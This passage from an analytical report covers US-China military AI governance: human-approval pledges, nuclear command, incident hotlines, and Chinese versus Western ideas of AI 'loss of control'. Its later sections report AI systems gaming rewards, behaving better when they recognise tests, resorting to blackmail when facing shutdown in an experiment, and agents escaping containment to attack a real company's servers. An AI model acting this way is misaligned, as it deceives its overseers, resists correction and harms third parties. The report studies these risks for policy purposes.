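| Notice of deployments and incidents | One side misreads an uncrewed craft's behaviour | Sun, Qi | None announced for uncrewed craft |
| Shared definitions | Negotiators agree on words they understand differently | Tsinghua CISS | Unofficial glossaries |

### Human approval

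Sun wants strict human approval or supervision wherever AI identifies targets for lethal attack. He adds that a military would have to show that its human control is real, because in many systems the person only gives formal approval and has little chance to intervene.

Sun would gradually let some surveillance and logistics systems run without constant human control, since they don't kill anyone directly. This could undermine the human approval he wants for other systems, because the officer who approves a shot may be relying on information from that surveillance software. Sun asks that people be able to trace such a system's actions afterwards, which would explain a mistaken shot but not prevent it.

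Kahl may limit his pledge to peacetime because approval is slow. An uncrewed boat on a peacetime patrol can wait for it, but a crewed destroyer could be hit by an incoming missile while waiting.

The governments may have agreed on something similar. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But he also described the agreement as covering only "major" military actions. That narrower version might allow a patrol boat to fire on a trawler without human involvement, which the broader one would prohibit.

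TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. In the Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asks for cooperation on AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but ties neither to military decisions. Washington had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared. For now, Bessent's statement is the only basis for saying that the two sides agreed on military decisions.

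A clearer text would still be hard to verify. Kahl points out that an observer can't easily tell a drone that contains AI from one that doesn't, and engineers could remove the approval step in an overnight update. Each navy could send the other a daily cryptographic fingerprint of its boats' logs. After an incident, a navy could then share the relevant log and prove that it hadn't changed the log since sending the fingerprint, though not that the log was accurate when recorded.

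### Nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. It doesn't cover the warnings, intelligence or attack plans that leaders see before they decide, and it doesn't define human control. The two leaders also didn't provide for inspections. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised more broadly to keep humans in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Lima wording leaves out "informing", although Chinese experts' worries about false alarms are mostly about the information leaders receive before deciding.

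Sun, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, describes the Lima consensus as keeping nuclear weapons always under human control, a broader commitment than the leaders stated. If a leader ordered an attack and a nuclear-armed underwater drone then found its own way to the target city, that would satisfy the Lima wording but perhaps not Sun's.

Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, and wants both sides to consider its benefits as well as its risks. He suggests dividing nuclear operations into steps, from deployment to decision-making, then identifying the risks in each and agreeing on red lines. For instance, the two countries might allow software to combine radar tracks but forbid it to send an alert straight to missile crews. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, said at Tsinghua that countries broadly agree AI should be kept strictly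 out of nuclear command (Yang, *'Machine warfare is coming'*). If Sun's view is common among Chinese experts, that consensus is weaker than Geiss suggests.

Kahl would add a pledge that neither country will use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command systems. This addresses the fear of intruders, but the pledge would be nearly impossible to verify because intrusions can go undetected.

Sun also wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the Lima principle. Britain and France already had a broader principle, so Russia's adoption would matter most. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. The account of their joint statement in City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* doesn't mention AI.

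### Testing and the military AI summits

Qi (2026) suggests in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that the two countries might eventually share some of their testing and validation practices. Kahl proposes that they exchange testing principles and documentation, but not code. For example, a navy could say that it tests every update in 500 simulated encounters without revealing what its boats do in them. The other navy would learn how much testing its rival claims to do, but couldn't verify the claim or predict how the boats would behave.

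Sun wants militaries to log every case in which a deployed AI system behaves very differently from what they expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target. Over time, the logs could help separate faults in the model from faults caused by outside events. But they record failures only after they happen, and one of those failures could start a military clash.

For domestic rules, Qi cites Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons designers to leave room for human judgement and senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. For China, he cites a global governance initiative and a position paper, which call on all countries to be prudent. The PLA may have unpublished rules of its own, but a foreign navy could not learn from the documents Qi cites how the PLA tests a weapon.

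China has also become less willing to sign international texts on military AI. It has faced this choice three times at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). These summits are part of what *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Paoli, 2025) describes as a rapid growth in such initiatives.

- In The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a "call to action" that asked countries to use military AI responsibly.
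- In Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". The United States was one of them and China was not.
- In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration. Neither China nor the United States did.

None of these texts is legally binding. The 2026 declaration called for clear chains of command, risk assessments and thorough testing, which Chinese experts also recommend, so its content alone doesn't explain China's refusal. Beijing usually says the UN should lead on such rules, and it may have objected to the forum. It may also have wanted to avoid commitments that were becoming more specific. Zhou Bo, the retired PLA colonel, said at Geiss's Tsinghua event that China and the United States should lead the rule-making and not wait for Europe.

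### What the Track II talks produced

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* lists the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as further sponsors. Fu Ying and John Allen led the first three rounds, which covered targets and data that should be off limits to AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. Fu said experts regarded the weaponization of AI as inevitable, so they were looking for a way to govern it.

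Each side has published project reports and three reports on terminology. The two glossaries could matter a great deal for incident reports. If one navy counts a near miss as an incident and the other counts only events that cause damage, the first will expect a call after a near miss and may take silence as a sign of hostile intent. Kahl therefore wants the two governments to agree on a list of incident types and on definitions of phrases such as "accidental disruption".

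The dialogue's published work on crises is a general model rather than a set of war stories. Sisson divides an AI-powered military crisis into four phases, which the patrol boat can illustrate:

1. *Initiation*: the boat's software misreads its sensors.
2. *Action*: the boat leaves its patrol line and rams a destroyer.
3. *Effect*: the collision injures sailors.
4. *Response*: the destroyer's government retaliates, perhaps with AI-enabled weapons that can fail in turn.

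Each safeguard could work at a different point in the model. Testing might prevent the misreading. Human approval might stop a boat from firing but wouldn't stop it from ramming. A hotline is useful only after the effect and before the response.

Sisson offers three ways to decide which dangers to govern first. Governments could multiply each danger's probability by its seriousness, count the scenarios in which it might occur, or start with the technology closest to deployment. Sun objects that nobody has enough data on real military AI failures to calculate the probabilities. He prefers to start with mature technology while watching for newer systems that arrive sooner than expected. He also wants more specific scenarios than Sisson's, such as unintended escalation on a land border or in disputed waters, which the two countries could use for joint exercises.

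Qi says that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example. The Lima statement deals with a subject the experts had discussed, but that doesn't show that their discussions led to it.

### The AI-incident channel

Chinese and American officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Two years later, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a new intergovernmental dialogue. After their September 2026 summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue was due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, noted that the channel had no start date and that the governments had not said which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other.

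It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as planned. Before leaving for Shenzhen, Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump returned with a promise of "joint guardrails" on AI but no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Neither report describes a separate session of the dialogue.

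Military AI doesn't seem to be the main subject of the US-China AI dialogue. Bessent set up the dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and neither man is a military commander. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI in September during trade consultations. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent named as topics AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. He also expects the countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), and the word "release" suggests commercial models more than weapons.

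American analysts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect most incidents to be civilian, such as an AI agent that breaks into websites or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Sisson says both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command.

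Qi's version would suit the military better. In June 2026 he proposed a hotline that the two sides would use only to establish whether an AI anomaly is real, local, faked or spreading, not to settle blame or solve the crisis. Each side would fill in a short template with the time of the event, the sector affected, how confident it was about who was responsible, any signs of faking and what it had done to contain the problem.

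Such a call is too slow to stop two machines that respond to each other within seconds, but it could prevent another incident or keep leaders from retaliating after the first.

The call would also have to be believable, since governments can lie about malfunctions. Suppose, for illustration, that the other side thinks an accident and a provocation are equally likely. If a government would always report a real accident, and would falsely report one after 80 per cent of provocations, the call raises the chance of an accident from 50 to only 56 per cent. If the government also recalls every boat with the same software, which it would always do after an accident but might do after only 10 per cent of provocations, the chance rises to 91 per cent. The line about containment is therefore the most useful in Qi's template, because the other navy can see whether the boats have left.

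The person answering also needs to know that the caller is genuine. Kahl wants agreed ways to verify voices and texts, and a promise that neither government will use AI to imitate the other's messages.

### Would anyone answer?

China's record on answering calls is poor. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach officials who would talk to him. The two defence ministries opened a hotline in 2008. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, then the White House's senior official for Asia, said that the few times Washington had used it, it had rung for hours in an empty room.

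In the two recent cases, China refused openly and gave reasons. It blamed Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan when it cancelled military talks in August 2022. In February 2023 it declined a call from the American defence secretary, and its Defence Ministry said that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Both explanations imply that communication depends on the other side's good behaviour, whereas Americans tend to want it most when relations are at their worst.

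China also has a more strategic objection to hotlines. At a conference in Singapore in June 2023, Li Shangfu, then defence minister, said that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away from China's waters and airspace. On this view, a hotline makes it safer for the United States to keep sending them. If a hotline halved the risk of each close encounter but American patrols doubled as a result, China would face just as many accidents as before. This depends on Washington sending more patrols because a hotline exists, and Li offered no evidence that it would.

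*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, has the same problem. Its design includes incident notification and reviews afterwards, and it adapts the format of the two militaries' talks on safety at sea, which China cancelled after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and resumed only in 2024.

China doesn't always refuse calls, however. General Li Zuocheng took calls from his American counterpart, Mark Milley, in October 2020 and January 2021, when Milley wanted to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. An AI incident might also give Beijing a reason to call Washington, for example to explain a malfunction on a Chinese boat. Communication would be harder if an American drone killed Chinese sailors, because Chinese leaders would need to hear that nobody had ordered the attack but might be too angry to take the call.

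Xiao, in her reply to Sisson, asks both countries to keep official channels open even in a crisis, which China did not do in 2022 or 2023. A technical desk might be easier to keep open than a line between ministers, because answering it would be less of a political gesture. Triolo expects the new channel to need dedicated technical staff. If leaders on both sides authorized the staff in advance to exchange something like Qi's template, nobody would have to decide during a crisis whether to reply to the other government. The PLA's preference for central control makes such standing permission difficult, but the two countries could at least test the line. Operators on the hotline between Washington and Moscow exchange test messages every hour. If China answered such messages for months and then stopped, Washington would learn that the line was going unanswered before it needed to make a real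 call.

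## Do Chinese experts mean what Western AI-safety researchers mean by loss of control?

A channel for AI incidents would be of limited use if the people at each end meant different things by "loss of control". An American caller might report that an AI agent had copied itself onto servers nobody could find, while the Chinese officer who answered thought of a drone that had left its patrol area. Western experts also use the phrase in both senses, so some of the caller's own colleagues at the Pentagon would probably think of the drone too.

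### Two Western literatures

AI-safety researchers usually reserve "loss of control" for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control would take extreme effort or sacrifice, or be impossible. Such a system would need the ability to undermine human oversight, for example by hiding what it was doing, and a tendency to use that ability. It would also have to be deployed in a way that gave it the chance, such as with access to cloud computers. A runaway patrol boat would not meet this definition, because the navy could sink it or wait for it to run out of fuel.

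Most researchers who worry about such a tendency expect it to come from misalignment, in which a system learns to pursue something other than what its makers intended. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on this problem in national security, describes two laboratory examples. In one, people watched a robotic arm through a camera and rewarded it for grasping an object. The arm learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping. In the other, a program learned to run through obstacle courses to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and still ran to the right.

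Some researchers think loss of control could end in human extinction. Others think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that people would notice and stop it in time.

Research on military risk starts from more familiar faults. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, covers only algorithms that do a specific task and excludes artificial general intelligence. One of his main examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 saw a computer report an American nuclear attack and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position would believe the computer.

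He expects trust in a military AI system to go through three stages. At first people think it works better than it does, so they stop looking for errors. After some disappointments they trust it less than it deserves, and may ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, their trust comes to match its performance. The most dangerous time is when a military is enthusiastic enough to field a system that still has serious faults.

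Horowitz also expects governments confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI in nuclear systems. If he is right, and American AI exposes China's missiles as some Chinese authors fear, China itself would be tempted to automate.

| | AI-safety research | Military-risk research |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A system learns the wrong objective, or somebody directs it to escape | Unreliable software, users who trust it too much, combat at machine speed |
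| The system's own goals | Central | Usually absent |
| Scale of harm | Up to permanent loss of human control, or extinction | From friendly fire to nuclear war |
| Time horizon | Mostly future systems with greater abilities | Systems in service or close to it |
| Remedy | Alignment research, monitoring, limits on what a system can reach | Testing, training, agreements between rivals |

### How Chinese military writing compares

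The Chinese defence experts whom Bresnick translates in Lawfare write that AI systems nobody can fully explain may show "unexpected behavior" and so cause accidents. This account of how control is lost could fit either the Western literature on misaligned systems or the one on unreliable systems, since both kinds of system surprise their operators.

CNAS suggests telling them apart by asking what happens when the system becomes more capable. Suppose a navy trains a patrol boat in simulations and rewards it for every minute that rival vessels stay behind a line. The boat learns that ramming them keeps them away longest. With better sensors and a faster engine, it will ram more of them. But a boat that rams ships because it misjudges distances will ram fewer with better sensors.

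Most of the improvements Chinese experts ask for in Bresnick's longer study, such as more combat data and better sensors, would help the second boat but not necessarily the first. These experts seem to be thinking of machines that are not yet good enough.

The translated passages do not mention AI systems with goals of their own. Even the passage that warns of "infinite escalation" doesn't explain why autonomous systems would escalate. The controllability concerns in the longer study's table also don't include a system pursuing an unintended objective.

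This omission could matter a great deal to an authoritarian government. Horowitz argues that such governments may find military robots attractive because human soldiers can turn their weapons on the regime. A few loyal officers could run a large robotic force from a central command post. He thinks Leninist states such as China may be especially prone to centralize control of their forces this way. Kania expected Chinese leaders to be reluctant to hand control to machines, for fear of losing the Party's absolute command. Robots would solve the regime's loyalty problem only if they had no objectives besides the ones their operators gave them, so a misaligned force would bring the problem back.

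The scale of harm the Chinese authors describe is again close to that in the military literature. According to one passage, unexplained AI behaviour could increase "the risk of accidental nuclear conflict", and another links autonomous weapons to conflicts that "threaten strategic stability". A nuclear war could kill as many people as some of the disasters AI-safety researchers fear, but the survivors would still govern themselves, whereas in the worst scenarios those researchers consider, people never regain control.

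A machine without goals can also cause great harm. Paul Scharre points out in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) that Stuxnet, a cyber weapon aimed at Iranian centrifuges, infected computers in 150 countries. Built-in safeguards kept it from damaging them. The Russian worm NotPetya had no such safeguards, and it caused $10 billion in damage when it spread beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017.

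The Chinese passages are mostly about the near future. One connects uncontrollable crises with "the large-scale military application of artificial intelligence", which armed forces are already pursuing. AI-safety researchers have mostly worried about later systems, because existing ones could not work alone for long enough to escape human control and stay outside it. Qi Haotian's 2025 article for Chinese academics classifies AI risks by how serious they are and how easy they are to recognize, so it can cover both kinds of danger. In this scheme, military deployment is among the most serious risks. Technical faults tend to be easy to recognize, while complex interactions and slow, indirect effects are hard. A weapon that had learned the wrong objective without anyone noticing would presumably be both serious and hard to recognize.

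The remedies differ for the same reason. Chinese experts who fear that untested systems will cause "uncontrolled conflict escalation" want more testing. Horowitz recommends educating users and building confidence between rivals. He suggests that countries share information about deployments through an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Qi and Sun propose similar exchanges.

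Testing is a weaker remedy for misalignment, because a model may behave better when it recognizes a test. In some alignment tests, according to CNAS, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80 per cent of the time, up from less than 10 per cent for the previous version. If a military model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs, and just as often in tests, about 300 tests give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once. If it recognizes 80 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, the same chance requires about 1,500 tests, and if it recognizes every test, testing can't reveal the fault.

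Horowitz is somewhat reassured that armed forces want their systems to work and so have every reason to find dangerous flaws before relying on them. That is a good argument about a missile that misses, but it applies less well to a model that performs well until it encounters a situation where its learned objective diverges from its operators' intentions.

On these five points, the translated Chinese passages are much closer to Western military-risk research than to AI-safety research. But they are brief extracts that an American analyst chose for an article about escalation, so their focus on escalation is unsurprising. They also date from before most strategists anywhere were thinking about large language models.

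Western military writing from about the same time had a similar gap. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) identifies five ways in which military AI could increase the risk of war:

- improvements that together give China a military edge
- effects on information and decision-making
- uncrewed autonomous systems
- intelligence and surveillance
- command, control and communications

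None of these headings is about an AI system with the wrong goals. In those years, Chinese military authors and Western safety researchers probably differed more because of their professions than their countries.

### The exceptions

The clearest exception is Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at China University of Political Science and Law and wrote the glossary entry on loss of control for Tsinghua CISS. The entry includes a definition of "behavioral loss of control" from a 2025 white paper on AI agents. Under that definition, an agent leaves its intended course because of "objective-function misalignment", a failure in managing its resources or "evolutionary drift", and the physical consequences are unpredictable. The patrol boat that learned to ram ships would be an example of objective-function misalignment.

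The English wording may exaggerate the similarity. The Chinese text uses 目标函数失配, in which 失配 is an engineering term for a mismatch between things that should fit together. Li evidently knows the idea of alignment, because the usual Chinese term for aligning AI with human values, 价值对齐, appears elsewhere in the entry, among measures taken from a government-backed safety framework. But Li's own definition of loss of control covers any system that doesn't run according to human objectives, which could include a boat with a flat battery. The definition covers misalignment but doesn't distinguish it from an ordinary breakdown.

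A few authors in the armed forces also consider AI beyond today's weapons. Liao Wei and his co-authors worry about how capable "strong" AI could become, but don't explain how its goals would come to differ from its makers' goals.

The AI systems that Fang Binxing imagined defending their "right to survive" do have aims of their own, but Fang is a network security expert, not a soldier. CNAS describes a later experiment in which Anthropic's researchers tested something similar. They gave language models access to an invented company's email, from which the models could learn that an executive was having an affair and that the company planned to shut the models down. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail. CNAS cautions that the scenario was contrived and that misbehaviour in real use had so far been milder.

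The AI researchers with ties to Tsinghua who let language models order simulated nuclear strikes came closest to connecting loss of control with accidental escalation. They recorded disobedience and deception by the models, which are much closer to what Western safety researchers mean by loss of control than a misread radar track is.

Chinese military writing therefore does discuss a system's own goals, but seldom. The writers who do so tend to be lawyers, network specialists and AI researchers who approach military questions from outside.

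### China's safety frameworks

Chinese standards officials had already written about AI that seeks power. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, published the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. The English version is SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes the framework as a way to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

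According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, this first version already contained most of the scenario Li quotes from the revision, in which AI copies itself, seeks power and competes with humans for control. The scenario is similar to those in Western safety papers.

The committee released a revised version on 15 September 2025. It keeps the original structure but classifies risks in more detail and introduces principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The power-seeking scenario now begins with a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence, and a new principle calls for trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. The Straits Times reported that an expert commentary on the cyberspace regulator's website said this principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival, including "AI breaking loose". Sheehan and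 Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also see growing Chinese concern about loss of control in a new standards roadmap.

Unlike the Western account, the Chinese scenario includes self-awareness, and the word "awakening" appears in the Chinese title of the risk. Western researchers define the dangerous abilities by what a system does, whether or not it is conscious. A regulator who waited for signs of self-awareness could miss a system that, like the program that ran past the coin, had learned the wrong objective and was pursuing it without any awareness.

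The framework's best-known passage on weapons is about misuse rather than loss of control. As China Daily (2025) quotes it, the danger is that extremists or terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The remedy Li quotes is tighter control over how people use AI in these fields.

An autonomous PLA weapon fits neither passage well, because it is neither a superintelligent system competing with humanity nor in the hands of terrorists. AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI policy documents, classifies the first framework as applying mainly to the private sector and not to government. The official Chinese text closest to Western AI-safety research is therefore addressed mainly to companies, and it would be a mistake to read it as a statement about how the PLA manages its weapons.

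Regulators have since turned to AI agents, which can act on their own over many steps. Guidelines issued in May 2026 require developers to get better at detecting, stopping and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to The Straits Times. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and tampering with algorithms. Users are supposed to have the final say over an agent's decisions, which is close to the human approval that Chinese experts want for weapons and has the same weaknesses.

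### Borrowed ideas or a shared problem?

Chinese and American experts could have reached similar conclusions by reading each other or by working with the same technology. There is some evidence that Chinese experts read Western work. For example, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association cited a European article on "flash wars".

Western writers also draw on Chinese sources. Scharre writes of the "intelligentization" of warfare, a term he says he is borrowing from the Chinese military. Horowitz supports his argument about overconfidence partly with a 2013 study by Wang Shanhui, Wang Zongjun and Tian Yuan, who found that overconfident managers at Chinese firms invested more in new technology, though only in high-tech firms outside state control.

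But borrowing can't explain all of the similarity. Neural networks are hard to explain wherever they are built, so Chinese researchers can run into the same problem on their own. Some of their complaints, such as those about the PLA's lack of combat data, are also too specific to China to have been copied from Western work.

The power-seeking scenario in the safety framework is more likely to have come from abroad. An engineer can learn from a failed test that a missile's software is unreliable, but not that AI might one day gather resources and copy itself. AI-safety researchers had been discussing that scenario for years. The Chinese drafters added to it, though, by including the possibility that AI becomes self-aware.

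The source of an idea is weak evidence of whether its author believes it, but it affects how much weight to give the agreement between the two countries' views. Chinese experts' complaints about data and testing are partly independent evidence that these problems are real. The frameworks show that Chinese regulators take a Western worry seriously, but they add little evidence that it is justified.

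### The AI agents that got out

In the summer of 2026, power-seeking AI began to seem more plausible. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that AI agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity evaluations, according to CNAS (2026). In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times.

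METR, an American organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack. It reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Like the robotic arm that learned to look successful, the agents were pursuing a score, and they attacked a real company's computers in the process.

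Under the strict Western definition, this was not a full loss of control, because OpenAI was able to contain the agents. It fits Li's definition, since the agents departed from what people intended and nobody stopped them in time. It fits the military-risk literature less well, because the agents were not brittle or confused, and a less capable system would have done less harm.

The incident also shows how a misaligned agent could start a military crisis. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese military server during a confrontation over Taiwan, officials in Washington could have sincerely denied involvement for a week. They would then have had to tell Beijing that the intruder had no military purpose and was trying to do well in a test. Chinese leaders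 would have had little reason to believe this explanation, even though it was true.

Chinese security officials have reacted publicly to American models, though in different terms. On 13 September 2026, State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. According to The Straits Times's summary of his article, he attributes the danger to the models' power and calls for stronger AI security across the board. A minister responsible for counter-intelligence would naturally think first of an adversary using such a model. An AI agent that attacked without orders would threaten the same infrastructure, but deterring the American government would not stop it.

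Other Chinese reactions were more political. The state newspaper Global Times dismissed Anthropic's calls to slow down AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. Chinese companies argue that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, help defenders because security teams can inspect and run them themselves. They could point to the attack on Hugging Face, which analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, after more restricted American models had proved less useful. Kimi K3's escape a few weeks later made it harder to treat the problem as purely American.

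Two days after Chen's article appeared, *PLA Daily* published Xie Siqiang's commentary, which includes the sentence about out-of-control autonomous systems escalating a conflict. Xie's phrase could cover both an agent that breaks out of a test and a drone with a faulty sensor. The term *shikong* is hard to translate because it is so broad. Chinese authors can also use it for new kinds of failure, which makes it hard for foreign readers to tell when they are doing so.

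### Is the gap closing?

American military analysts have started to adopt the safety researchers' ideas. Scharre writes that a capable AI system might secretly work against its own user, and calls such scheming a new insider threat for armed forces. CNAS argues that misalignment may be more likely in military use than elsewhere. War produces situations that training did not cover, and enemies create more of them on purpose. Military work also requires secrecy and deception, so developers would have to train a model to deceive an enemy but never its own commanders.

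This change is far from complete. Horowitz still concentrates on specific uses of AI. In its January 2026 AI strategy, which CNAS quotes, the Pentagon says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The sentence at least shows that American defence officials now use the term "alignment" for the problem, even if they have decided to accept the risk.

China has moved in the same direction, but mostly in civilian institutions. Li's glossary entry, the revised framework and the rules for agents all appeared within about a year, and Xi mentioned loss of control in July 2026. Su and Jia attribute the growing worry about advanced AI to breakthroughs in large language models, which suggests Chinese security scholars are responding to the same developments as their Western colleagues.

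The idea may also enter PLA writing as the technology changes. The older Chinese articles discuss programs that label ships, which can make mistakes but have little opportunity to pursue a plan. CNAS reports that the PLA is now looking to put large language models throughout its command and intelligence systems. If those models become agents that carry out long tasks, their developers will have to ask whether a model that behaves well in tests will also do so in a crisis.

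Chinese experts may avoid asking in public whether China's own military AI could deceive its commanders. A Washington think tank can publish a paper about how American military AI might deceive American commanders, but a PLA engineer who wrote the same about a Chinese system would be suggesting that the Party could lose command of its own weapons. The engineer would probably find it easier to write about an American system.
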